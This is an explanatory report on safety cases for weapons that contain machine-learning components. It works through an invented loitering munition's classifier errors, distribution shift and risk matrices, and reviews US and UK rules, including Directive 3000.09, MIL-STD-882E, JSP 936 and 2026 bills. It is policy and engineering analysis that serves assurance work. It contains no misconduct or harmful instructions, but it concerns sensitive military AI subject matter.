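# Safety Cases and Behavioural Constraints for Weapons with Machine Learning Components

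## What is a safety case, and what changes when part of a weapon is learned from data?

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft, and the UK Ministry of Defence expects them for military equipment. The method was developed for machines whose behaviour was specified in advance, in drawings or code. Some weapons now contain a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. The usual example is an image classifier, software that assigns a label such as "tank" or "tractor" to what a camera records. Reviewers have no written rules to check for how the classifier tells the two apart, so the safety case must support that part of the argument in another way.

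### Safety when harm is the purpose

Safety cases are part of a wider discipline called system safety. *System Safety* (2012), the US Department of Defense standard better known as MIL-STD-882E, defines this discipline as the use of engineering and management methods to reach acceptable risk throughout a system's life, within the limits of cost, time and military effectiveness. Risk here combines how bad an accident would be with how probable it is. Because the aim is acceptable risk rather than zero risk, somebody has to decide what counts as acceptable.

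The other basic terms are easier to understand with an example. The example used here is a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. The weapon and all figures given for it below are invented. The munition uses a camera and an image classifier to search an assigned area for armoured vehicles. It has an area limit, a time limit after which it may no longer attack, and a radio link to an operator.

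A failure mode is a way in which a component or system can stop working as its designers intended. For this munition, the obvious one is a false nomination, in which the classifier proposes a non-target, such as a tractor, as a target. A hazard is a condition of the whole system that can lead to unintended harm, such as the armed munition heading for the tractor when nobody is going to stop it. Engineers distinguish the two because a failure mode need not become a hazard if another part of the system catches it. A hazard can also arise when every component works, for example if the classifier correctly identifies an armoured vehicle and a family is sheltering behind it. The UK Ministry of Defence, in *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), therefore tells contractors to consider the undesired effects of normal functions as well as failures.

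Weapons are an unusual subject for this discipline because a munition that kills someone, unlike a lift that does, may have worked as intended. The official definitions therefore specify unintended harm. For the UK Ministry of Defence, an accident causes "unintended harm"; for the US Department of Defense, a mishap results in "unintentional" death, injury or damage. In a briefing on the American standard hosted by NDIA, the US defence industry association, the presenters explain that "unplanned" was added to the definition of a hazard because mishaps are typically not planned events.

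The safety case for a weapon mainly concerns unintended engagements, meaning the use of force against a person or object that the commander or operator did not intend to attack. The weapon may strike the wrong target, or the right sort of target at the wrong place or time. An armoured vehicle that was a proper target at two o'clock may not be one after a ceasefire at three, but a classifier that recognises armoured vehicles perfectly would still nominate it.

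The 2012 foreword to the American standard described protecting personnel, systems and property from accidents but did not mention civilians, although the text did list the public among those whom a hazard might affect. Hales (2023) reports in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* that an amendment of September 2023 added the risk of civilian harm to the foreword, along with a definition. The definition covers civilian deaths and injuries from military operations regardless of intent, so it is broader than that of "mishap". It includes deaths that a commander foresaw and accepted, and engineering evidence about the weapon cannot settle whether those deaths were justified.

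### Claims, arguments and evidence

The British definition asks for a case that is "compelling, comprehensible and valid" for a given application in a given environment. In practice engineers build one from claims (statements about the system), evidence (test results, analyses, records) and arguments (the reasons why the evidence supports the claim). For the invented munition's area limit, a small piece of the case might run:

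- Claim: the munition will not attack anything outside its assigned area.
- Argument: a conventional program, separate from the classifier, compares the munition's position with the boundary, allows a margin for position error, and blocks any attack beyond it.
- Evidence: a review of that program's code, measurements of position error, and records of test flights close to the boundary.

If an enemy feeds the munition a false satellite position, the program will compare that position with the boundary, so the argument also needs a claim about position error under interference, and evidence for it. A full case is a tree of such claims. *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance* (2019) sorts the steps in the tree into five types: splitting a claim into parts, giving a vague term a precise meaning, calculating or proving a value, attaching evidence directly to a claim, and replacing a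 claim about one object with a claim about an equivalent object.

Learned components cause most of the trouble at that last step, substitution. Suppose the claim is that the classifier will not nominate tractors as targets. There is no line of code about tractors to review. The developers have the classifier's record on test images, so they substitute a claim about those images for the claim about the battlefield, and must then show that the two are equivalent. The UK Ministry of Defence concedes in its notes that with machine learning it may be impossible to trace a requirement through to the software, and asks for alternative arguments. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) have published templates for such arguments.

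ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the British ministry's guidance for its own project teams, allows historical records, analysis and expert judgement as evidence, as well as tests. It also allows a project to go ahead with gaps in its safety information, provided the team sets limits on use and works out how to communicate them to users and who will enforce them. A rule such as "daylight only" is then part of the safety argument, so the argument depends on whoever launches the munition following that rule.

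### Learning is not autonomy

Autonomy concerns who or what makes a choice during a weapon's use, while learning concerns how developers produced the software that makes or informs that choice. Public debate tends to conflate "AI weapons" and "autonomous weapons". Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, object to this and recommend looking at individual functions instead of whole weapons.

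An anti-personnel mine shows autonomy without learning, since it "selects" whoever treads on it with no training data and often no computer. The British Army's ASGARD targeting system shows that learning can also be used without autonomous firing. According to Drone Wars' *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI*, software from the company Helsing identifies and "fingerprints" targets, which then go through legal review, an estimate of collateral damage and the choice of a weapon. Drone Wars is a campaign group that opposes the project, but its account of the steps draws on a detailed write-up of an exercise in Estonia. None of these steps requires a weapon to fire by itself, but Conn and colleagues warn that such decision-support software may lead to a significant increase in civilian deaths even with people in charge throughout.

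*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes an autonomous system as a repeating cycle: it senses its surroundings, builds an understanding of them, decides on an action and acts. This model is useful for locating learned components within a weapon. Target recognition is part of understanding, as is camera navigation, in which software matches the ground below to a stored map when satellite signals are lost. Engagement planning, which assigns munitions to targets and chooses their routes, is part of deciding. Terminal guidance, the steering in the last seconds before impact, runs through the whole cycle many times a second. Conventional code can do any of these jobs, and in many weapons still does, but the use of learned software is spreading. Examples of defence AI in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* include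 object recognition in surveillance and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in command systems and autonomous systems.

The learned component's place in the system affects what the safety case has to show. McDermid and colleagues analyse errors in a system's picture of the world, such as a classifier mistaking a tractor for a tank, separately from decisions that would be bad even if that picture were perfect, such as a planner sending the munition through a crowded market to reach a real tank.

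The same paper calls machine decision-making the most fundamental challenge in assuring such systems, and machine learning a secondary but very important one. That ranking seems right for robots in general, but solving one problem does not solve the other. When a system is autonomous, there may be no person in a position to notice a mistake. Putting an operator back in charge may address that, but a learned component would still have no written specification that lets a reviewer say in advance what a mistake looks like.

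### What training produces

An image classifier is a very long formula containing adjustable numbers, often millions, called weights. Developers collect images and have people label them as armoured vehicles, tractors, lorries or houses. They run each image through the formula and compare the output with the label, and a standard procedure adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the formula gets most of the training images right. Nobody writes a definition of a turret into the formula, and it may have come to depend on turrets, tracks, or the churned mud around the vehicles in the photographs.

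The developers then count errors on images that they kept out of training. Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, give the formal version. The quantity of interest is the true error,

R(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ y],

the probability that the classifier h gives the wrong label to an image x whose correct label is y, when the images come from some distribution D. Nobody can compute this, because nobody has the whole of D. What developers can compute is the fraction of errors on m test images,

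R̂(h) = (1/m) × (the number of test images that h labels wrongly),

and this estimates R(h) only so far as the test images come from the same distribution as the images in use. For a weapon the overall error is not even the right figure. The safety case needs the rate of false nominations among non-targets, and a classifier with an excellent overall score can owe it to the easy cases.

The formula outputs a raw number for each label, and a final step usually converts these numbers into positive scores that add up to 1. If the raw numbers are 4 for "armoured vehicle" and 1 for "anything else", the score for an armoured vehicle is e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹), or about 0.95. The calculation does not measure how often objects with that score turn out to be armoured vehicles, so the score should not be read as a 95% chance that the object is one. Mohseni and colleagues report that in deep networks these scores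 do not fully represent uncertainty and cannot guarantee a warning of failure. Developers can compare scores with observed frequencies and correct them, but this again depends on a sample of images. They also have to choose a threshold above which the munition nominates a target. With a higher threshold, the munition makes fewer false nominations but misses more vehicles.

A neural network classifier whose weights no longer change can be fully deterministic, even though its errors are described with probabilities. The same image goes through the same arithmetic and gets the same score. The probabilities come from the variety of images. Similarly, a printed map with a few mistakes never changes, but the chance that it misleads a traveller depends on where travellers go. Running the same image a thousand times therefore adds nothing to the evidence about error rates, while running a thousand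 different images may add a great deal. Some systems do behave at random, for instance those that go on learning in service or draw random numbers as they run, so Allsopp, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Safety Argument for Autonomous Systems that Use Machine Learning*, had good reason to ask which arguments survive "nondeterministic and emergent behaviours".

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train and test a component and the data it receives in use. Snow, a dusty lens or a new pattern of camouflage net can cause it. To contain the problem, engineers state an operational design domain, which is the terrain, weather, targets, links and interference for which they designed and assessed the system. The term comes from self-driving cars, and McDermid and colleagues call the same idea an operational domain model. For the invented munition, the domain might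 be open farmland in daylight without snow, with a list of vehicle types and working satellite navigation. *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications* (Murali, 2026) treats use in an unsuitable environment as a source of hazards separate from malfunction.

A stated domain helps, but it does not rule out shift. People define domains by conditions they can observe, and the classifier's errors may depend on something else. In harvest week, for example, the terrain and light may match the specification while the fields are full of combine harvesters that rarely appeared in the test images. Opponents will also build decoys and park vehicles in barns to make the images unfamiliar. Dstl's *Assurance of artificial intelligence and autonomous systems*, a plain-language guide from the British defence laboratory, observes that people most often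 want confidence about unexpected or unusual situations. Developers are also likely to have the fewest images of those situations.

### From one object to one sortie

Suppose now that the munition examines 200 non-target objects on each sortie, and that the classifier wrongly nominates 1 in 10,000 of them. That sounds like a very good classifier. The chance that it handles any one object correctly is 1 − 0.0001 = 0.9999. If errors on different objects are independent, the chance that it handles all 200 correctly is 0.9999 multiplied by itself 200 times, and the chance of at least one false nomination in the sortie is

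1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0198,

or about 2%. That is one sortie in fifty.

The errors may not be independent. A farmyard may hold six tractors of the same make, and a classifier that gets one wrong will probably get the others wrong too. However the errors are related, the chance of at least one cannot exceed 200 × 0.0001, or 2%, so assuming independence does not make the figure much too low. Clustering instead concentrates the errors in fewer sorties. In the extreme case where all 200 objects look alike, only one sortie in 10,000 goes wrong, but on that sortie the classifier nominates all 200.

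The result depends far more on the rate itself. If distribution shift raises false nominations from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the same formula gives 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87% per sortie, even though the hardware has no fault and the model's weights have not changed.

A false nomination does not necessarily lead to an unintended engagement, because the munition's limits or its operator may still prevent the attack, but these safeguards do not all prevent the same errors. A tractor nominated inside the assigned area and before the time limit expires violates neither limit. In this design, only the operator can then stop the attack, and only if the link is working.

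## What do current rules require, and where do they assume conventional software?

The US rule that bears most directly on autonomous munitions is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers most weapons with autonomous functions, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically, but excludes mines and cyber weapons. The directive sets policy on design, testing and approval, and refers to the standard MIL-STD-882E for safety engineering. Britain has its own defence safety standards, a policy on AI and a separate regulator for military aviation. In both countries, the engineering standards were developed for code that people write, and the newer AI policies mostly supplement them.

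### What counts as a failure

The Pentagon's current directive defines unintended engagements to include attacks on the wrong person or object, and collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The first version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), counted only force "resulting in damage". The current version drops those words, so a weapon that mistakenly dives at a tractor and misses now counts too. This is useful for a safety case because the miss reveals the same error that a hit would.

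"Failure" is broader still, meaning a loss of intended functionality or an inability to perform "as intended or designed". The listed causes include coding errors, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield, and distribution shift fits under the last of these. For example, if the classifier nominates a combine harvester as a target during harvest week, the weapon has failed even though no part of it broke.

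The phrase "as intended or designed" fits the classifier less well. The design documents can specify what the program that checks the area limit should do at every position, but for the classifier they can specify little more than an error rate. If the design allows one false nomination per 10,000 non-targets, and that one is a tractor, the error is within the design but contrary to the intention. The definition still covers this error, because departing from either the intention or the design is enough, but an engineer comparing the classifier with its specification would find nothing wrong.

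The Department of Defense also defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives. This expressly does not mean the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never attacking. The directive gives no figure for "acceptable", but leaves the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to determine minimum thresholds of risk and reliability as a research priority.

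The stated purpose of testing and training also changed. In 2012 it was to "ensure" that weapons function as anticipated, and since 2023 it has been to provide "sufficient confidence" that they do. The newer wording is more accurate for anything statistical. But the directive does not specify how much confidence is enough, or require a safety case arguing that the confidence is sufficient.

### Limits of time and area, and the lost link

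Under the directive, a weapon must complete its engagements within a timeframe, a geographic area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints", consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. Of these limits, the 2012 version mentioned only the timeframe.

Suppose a headwind slows the munition so that its time limit will expire ten seconds before impact. It can request more time or abandon the attack, but if the radio link is down, it can only abandon it. Time and area limits are behavioural constraints, which restrict what the weapon may do whatever its learned components output. Conventional code can check both with a clock and a position fix. The "other" constraints are harder to check. If the designers assumed fields without snow, the munition has to recognise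 snow to detect that it has left its limits, and the component that recognises snow will probably be learned too. The directive puts all these constraints in one sentence, as if a weapon could check them all in the same way.

The 2012 version also had a rule for semi-autonomous weapons, those meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected, when they were mounted on or integrated with unmanned platforms. Designers had to make sure that, if communications degraded or failed, the weapon would not select and attack a target unless an authorised operator had already chosen it. The Department of Defense dropped this rule in 2023 but still lists communications degradation as a cause of failure.

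Dropping the lost-link rule changes little for a munition designed to find and attack targets by itself when jammed. Such a weapon has an autonomous mode, so it needs approval from senior officials under either version of the directive unless an exemption applies. The change matters more for a weapon that nobody meant to act alone. The 2012 rule required designers to prevent it from doing so. The 2023 text exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review if they have no mode in which they are "intended to function" autonomously, so the exemption depends on the designers' intention. If a learned planner unexpectedly picks a new target after the link drops, that was never an intended mode. The general duty to minimise failures still applies, but testers no longer have a specific lost-link requirement to test against.

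In June 2026 Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (S.4697) in the U.S. Senate. The bill would restore the rule and extend it to autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. When communications degrade, the weapon could not select and attack individual targets, groups, "or general classes or specific types of targets" that an operator had not previously selected. The wording leaves unclear whether an operator who chose "armoured vehicles" before launch has selected the particular vehicle that the invented munition finds after losing its link. On a strict reading, the operator has not selected it, and the munition must stop attacking. On a looser reading, choosing the class is enough, and the safeguard does very little to protect a tractor that the classifier has mistaken for an armoured vehicle.

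### Tests and approvals

The directive requires "rigorous" verification and validation of hardware and software, which means checking that the system meets its requirements and that those requirements suit its use. It also requires realistic testing against opponents who adapt, with analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour. Testers must confirm that any AI is robust "according to design requirements".

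The directive is less clear about who makes those requirements precise. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees the writing of "concrete, testable requirements for all non-AI elements" of these weapons. For the AI elements, the same official works with the Pentagon's chief AI officer on testable requirements that implement five ethical principles, which say AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Turning a principle such as "reliable" into a maximum rate of false nominations for harvesters at dusk takes several further decisions. The military services could make those decisions for each weapon, but the directive provides central oversight of concrete requirements for the conventional parts, for which they were already easier to write.

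Changes made to a weapon after its first operational test must also be tested. In 2012, the Department of Defense required a regression test, in which engineers rerun earlier tests to check whether a change has broken anything that used to work. The 2023 version of the rule instead requires testing by the "best-available" means to show that critical safety features have not degraded. The looser wording may be more realistic for learned software. A programmer who edits one module can often show which other modules the edit could affect, but retraining a network may change all its weights at once. Passing all the old test images is therefore weak evidence of how a retrained classifier will handle other images.

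Both versions organise the retesting around operating states. A state transition matrix lists the moves a system can make between states. For the munition, the states might be transit, search, track, attack and abort, and the matrix would show that it can go from track to attack but not straight from transit to attack. Under the 2023 text, new or revised states need additional tests, and changes to the matrix may require a full operational test of the whole system. This suits written control logic. Retraining the munition's classifier, however, leaves the five states and the permitted moves unchanged. It changes which objects cause the munition to move from search to track, and the matrix does not record that. The general duty to test changes still applies, but the most specific trigger for a full retest could miss the most important change in the weapon.

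The directive also calls for testers to confirm that the software can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". This makes sense because opponents change their camouflage and the weapon has to keep up. But each fast update leaves less time to collect new evidence.

The directive requires three senior officials to approve autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering at the first and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment at the second. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to non-targets and that testing plans suit the consequences of an unintended engagement. Before fielding, they also check that someone is monitoring for changes in the environment, data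 inputs and use, which is the closest the directive comes to naming distribution shift.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the review, including semi-autonomous ones and operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming materiel targets. Suppose an operator sends the invented munition to look for armoured vehicles. That is a type of target, and under the directive a type, even a particular model of tank, is not a "specific target group". The munition is therefore autonomous and needs the review if it can attack unless the operator objects, but it is semi-autonomous and exempt if it must wait for the operator to select each vehicle. The classifier may be the same in both cases and make the same false nominations. The exemption relies on operators to catch them, but the classification does not address the evidence on how well people do that.

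A variant of an approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved. The directive does not define "substantially", and there is no obvious way to measure how much a retrained network differs from the approved one. Networks with very different weights can produce nearly the same outputs, and a small change to the weights can alter how a network classifies one kind of vehicle.

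### A directive under revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Secretary of Defense 90 days to update the directive. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the memorandum also requires an annual review, the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The update was due by 3 September. No new version appears to be public as of early December 2026, though the Pentagon may have written one without releasing it.

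DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the "compressed" timetable for the revision. In his letter, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would stop adversaries from manipulating autonomous weapons to cause friendly fire or civilian harm, and what safeguards would protect civilians in countries that host US forces. A safety case for a weapon has to consider people who want to cause an accident, which civilian safety standards seldom have to do.

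Analysts also disagree about how much of the directive to change. CSIS proposes updating the definitions to treat the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours an update over a complete rewrite. CSIS's wider boundary has some appeal for a safety case. If learned software on a headquarters computer proposes the wrong target and a conventional missile hits it, a safety case that covers only the missile will leave out the software's error.

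The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence authorisation act, the annual bill that sets defence policy, would make the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The Senate committee's draft would write more of the rules into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that it would codify the existing review process, specify criteria for testing, and require fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a repository of failures and near misses. The draft went to the full Senate on 15 June as *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). It includes substantial parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam, whose Senate version is the *Ultimate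 Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. Writing in the summer, Liang thought it uncertain whether the provisions would pass Congress.

Schiff's bill follows the directive closely but adds some requirements that suit learned components. Tests would have to include a realistic civilian presence, and evaluators would have to try to manipulate the AI as an adversary would. The weapon would also have to report the quality and sufficiency of the data it relies on to its operator in near-real time. An operator who learns that the camera lens is dusty has a reason to distrust a nomination even if its score is 0.95.

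Senator Kirsten Gillibrand went further with the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, bill S.4656. It would ban autonomous weapons apart from listed exceptions, such as defence of bases and ships and the interception of surface-to-air missiles. The invented munition, which searches for vehicles to attack, would be illegal unless Congress passed a resolution naming it, and that permission would expire after three years. For high-consequence uses of AI, the bill would require documents on intended missions and environments, known limitations, failure modes and assumptions, and fallback procedures for when the system degrades or behaves anomalously. These are nearly the same topics a safety case covers, but the list doesn't include the argument that connects them. A programme could list forty failure modes in one document and its tests in another without showing that the tests cover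 the failure modes.

### Severity, probability and who signs

The directive relies on MIL-STD-882E for the engineering. Engineers using it identify hazards, rate each for severity and probability, reduce the risk where they can, and ask an official to accept the remaining risk.

Severity has four categories. A catastrophic mishap could cause a death, a permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. A critical one could cause a permanent partial disability, put at least three people in hospital or cost between $1 million and $10 million. A marginal one could make someone miss at least one day of work or cause a loss of at least $100,000, and a negligible one falls below both of those thresholds. Probability has five levels, plus a sixth for hazards that engineers have eliminated. An appendix gives example probabilities of a mishap over the life of one item. The severity and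 probability ratings combine as follows.

| Chance over the life of one item | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable: 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional: 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote: 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
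| Improbable: less than 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The munition flies once, so its life is one sortie. Without distribution shift, the chance of at least one false nomination per sortie was about 2%. If nothing stopped the resulting attack and it always killed someone, the hazard would be "probable" and "catastrophic", which is a high risk. If the operator and other safeguards stopped 95% of these attacks, the chance of a fatal attack would fall to 0.0198 × 0.05, or just under 1 in 1,000, and the risk would be serious. If distribution shift then raised the chance of a false nomination to 87% per sortie, the chance of a fatal attack with the same safeguards would be 0.87 × 0.05, or about 4%, and the risk would be high again.

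A risk's rating determines who decides whether to accept it. Under Pentagon acquisition policy, the military service's top acquisition official accepts high risks, a programme executive officer (who oversees a group of programmes) accepts serious ones, and the programme manager accepts the rest. A representative of the future users must agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. An optimistic estimate of the classifier's error rate therefore makes the weapon look safer and can also move the decision to a more junior official, who is closer to the programme and its deadlines.

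### Software gets a different route

The standard's writers did not trust probability figures for software. They observed that the failure probability of a single software function is hard to determine and that historical data cannot supply it. So engineers first ask how much control the software has over dangerous hardware, and combine the answer with the severity of the possible mishap. The result sets the level of rigour, which is the amount of analysis and testing that the software must undergo. For a catastrophic mishap the levels are these:

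| Software control category | What the software does | What engineers must examine |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware with no possibility of safe intervention | Requirements, architecture, design and code |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls it, with time for an independent safeguard to intervene | Requirements, architecture, design and code |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that something else must complete, with independent back-ups | Requirements, architecture and design |
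| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, without the operator having to act to avoid a mishap | Requirements and architecture |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over dangerous hardware and supplies no safety information | Nothing further |

The first four categories also require in-depth safety testing. "Autonomous" here describes control over a hazard, so its meaning differs from that in the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon.

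The classifier in the munition falls in category 2 while the operator can veto an attack in time, and in category 1 once the link is down. Both categories require engineers to analyse the code, which contains instructions for multiplying numbers, adding them up and passing the results on. This code may be flawless even if the classifier mistakes a tractor for a tank. The classifier distinguishes the two using its weights, and a reviewer who reads a million weights learns almost nothing about how it does so.

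Under the standard, a programme that does not complete the required analysis for such software must record the software's contribution to risk as high. The manager must then either pay for the missing work or have the high risk formally assessed for acceptance. How this applies to the classifier depends on whether "code" includes its weights. If "code" means only the arithmetic, engineers can complete the analysis without examining anything the classifier learned. If it includes the weights, nobody can now complete the analysis as intended, and the risk stays high. Including the weights fits the rule's purpose better, but a manager under pressure would have an obvious reason to leave them out.

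The munition can be designed to avoid this problem. Giving an independent device time to intervene moves the classifier from category 1 to category 2, but doesn't reduce the analysis required. The classifier moves to category 3, where its code no longer has to be analysed, if its command cannot complete an attack without the operator or another device and independent back-ups cover each hazardous condition. The safety case then depends on the operator or device that completes the command, which must be good at catching the classifier's particular errors.

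### Where tracing stops

The dependence on written requirements is plainer in civil aviation. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, starts with high-level requirements for what the software must do. Developers refine these into low-level requirements, each detailed enough for a programmer to write code from it with no further information. They must then trace each requirement to the code that implements it and each piece of code back to a requirement, which is how reviewers find functions that nobody asked for. Testers derive their tests from the requirements and measure which parts of the code those tests exercise.

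This works for the munition's area limit. A high-level requirement might be that no attack occurs outside the assigned area. A low-level requirement might be to block the attack command whenever the distance to the boundary is smaller than the current position error. A reviewer can find the line of code that implements this and test it with distances equal to, slightly below and slightly above the position error.

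A team can write a high-level requirement that the classifier nominate armoured vehicles, with no more than one false nomination per 10,000 non-targets. But no low-level requirement describes how to recognise a turret, so the team can't trace the weights to one. Measuring how much code the tests exercise also helps little, because a typical image classifier puts every image through nearly all the same arithmetic. A single photograph of a tractor exercises almost the whole program, whatever label comes out. Coverage close to 100% would therefore provide substantial evidence about the area check but almost none about the classifier.

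The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, identifies the same gap. In its October 2025 regulatory notice, *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment*, it places the main differences between AI and traditional software "around low-level requirements and their verification". The Authority warns that the resulting risks may be hard to quantify, and says it cannot yet prescribe a solution that does not involve the system's architecture.

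### The British approach

British defence contractors work mainly to two safety standards. Defence Standard 00-056 covers safety management, including the safety case, and 00-055 covers programmable elements, which are software and electronics that developers configure for a task. Where requirements cannot be traced to learned software, the Ministry of Defence accepts alternative arguments. Under British policy, duty holders must also reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", even if it is already at an acceptable level. This roughly means reducing risk until the cost of reducing it further would grossly outweigh the benefit. A munition with a tolerable error rate could still fail this test if a cheap second sensor would halve the rate.

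JSP 936, the ministry's AI policy, dates from November 2024 and applies across defence. The Military Aviation Authority considers reliability the most relevant of the policy's five ethical principles to air safety. Developers must define performance targets for the AI in its operating context and demonstrate that it meets them, with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. Where AI replaces existing software or a human decision, a team may argue that the new arrangement performs at least as well overall. For target recognition, that argument would first require measuring how often people make errors, such as mistaking tractors for tanks, under the same conditions.

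In place of the missing low-level requirements, the regulator also suggests, drawing on JSP 936, that developers explain how hazard analysis, performance requirements, data requirements, the learning approach and the verification methods together show that the system behaves as its users need. For the munition, a data requirement might specify images of every common tractor and harvester in the region, in each season and at each hour of daylight. A reviewer can check whether the developers met that requirement, and has definite grounds for rejection if they didn't. This is weaker than tracing a requirement to a line of code, because a classifier can learn the wrong thing from good data.

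The notice covers AI that influences the flight path, propulsion or safety features of an aircraft. Camera navigation clearly qualifies. A target classifier is a less clear case, because its output steers the munition but the regulator is usually concerned with whether an aircraft flies safely. The notice is also guidance, so most of its advice is recommended, not required.

The regulator says that tests to verify correct behaviour in all foreseeable operating conditions are "infeasible", and that they are no substitute for proper assurance during development. Even an image of 32 by 32 pixels, each either black or white, can take 2¹⁰²⁴ forms, which is more than 10³⁰⁰, and a real camera image is far larger and has many shades. The regulator points out that complex conventional software has the same problem. Requirements and traceable code compensate for this in conventional software, but both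 are weak in learned software.

The regulator's approach is to reduce reliance on the learned component. It recommends that early applications use well-understood training methods on large, high-quality datasets, and that the model stay fixed while in use within a defined operational design domain. It also suggests using safety monitors, developed by traditional techniques, to keep the whole system's behaviour within limits. Software that keeps adapting in service would bring "significant certification challenges". A fixed model is compatible with the American wish for rapid reprogramming, since a team can retrain a model on the ground and install a new fixed version. But the evidence comes from testing a particular version, so each replacement needs a new argument for why the earlier results still apply.

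How closely the regulator scrutinises an uncertified drone depends on the danger it poses to people, its technical characteristics and its intended use. If the drone relies on adaptive software for a safety function, the regulator expects an assurance deficit, a gap in the evidence that leaves a safety claim uncertain. Teams may have to compensate with technical measures such as manual overrides and "kill" switches, or with restrictions on how the drone operates. For all aircraft, the safety case should include the risks from AI and the uncertainty in quantifying them. In the munition's case, "one in 10,000" would need a range and a statement of the conditions under which the developers measured it. MIL-STD-882E's matrix has no place for such a range. If the estimate runs from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 500 sorties, it crosses the boundary between a serious and a high risk, and someone must decide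 which official signs off the risk.

For certified aircraft, teams have to agree their approach with the regulator case by case. The regulator points them to several sources, including guidance from the European Union's aviation safety agency and AMLAS, a University of York method that provides patterns for safety arguments about machine learning. It also lists a process standard for aviation products that use AI, which the industry committees SAE G-34 in the United States and EUROCAE WG-114 in Europe were jointly drafting. A finished standard would give developers and regulators a shared list of activities and evidence, as DO-178C does for conventional software. But it would be a civil standard, so its users would still have to address issues specific to weapons, such as an opponent who hides tanks under harvest tarpaulins.

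### Lawful and safe are separate findings

The Department of Defense also requires a preliminary legal review of an autonomous weapon before formal development and a completed one before fielding. The review must address all applicable domestic and international law, in particular the law of war. Britain has a similar duty under Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges parties to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances.

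A legal review assesses whether there are lawful ways to use a weapon and whether any rule forbids it outright. A safety case estimates how likely the weapon is to do something its users did not intend, and gives the evidence for that estimate. A weapon can pass one and fail the other. An ordinary artillery shell with an unreliable fuse may endanger its own crew, even though it is a lawful kind of weapon. A blinding laser could work as designed and be very safe for its operators but still be illegal.

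The safety case and the legal review depend on each other more than usual when a weapon has learned components. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, and a lawyer cannot judge whether a munition can do this without knowing how often, and where, it confuses tractors with tanks. Those figures would naturally come from the safety case. The legal review may also produce limits, such as no use near villages, that become constraints in the safety case. If a retrained classifier has a different error rate, both documents may be out of date. Schiff's bill addresses this by requiring the Pentagon to monitor for changes that call for further testing or legal review.

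The directive lets the Deputy Secretary of Defense waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 version excluded the legal review from any waiver. The 2023 version omits this exception, but a separate clause, which the waiver does not cover, still requires the military services to carry out legal reviews. ETO AGORA, a database of AI legislation, lists a provision that would require the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days and give the reason and expected duration.

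International rules specific to these weapons are less developed. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. States have discussed the subject for years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and in 2023 their group of experts agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. Most of these measures resemble the American limits on time and area. The limit on scale is an addition, and it matters when many weapons share a fault. If a unit launches fifty munitions with the same classifier over fields full of the same type of harvester, they are likely to make the same mistake. A cap on the number of attacks would limit the harm even if the estimated error rate were wrong.

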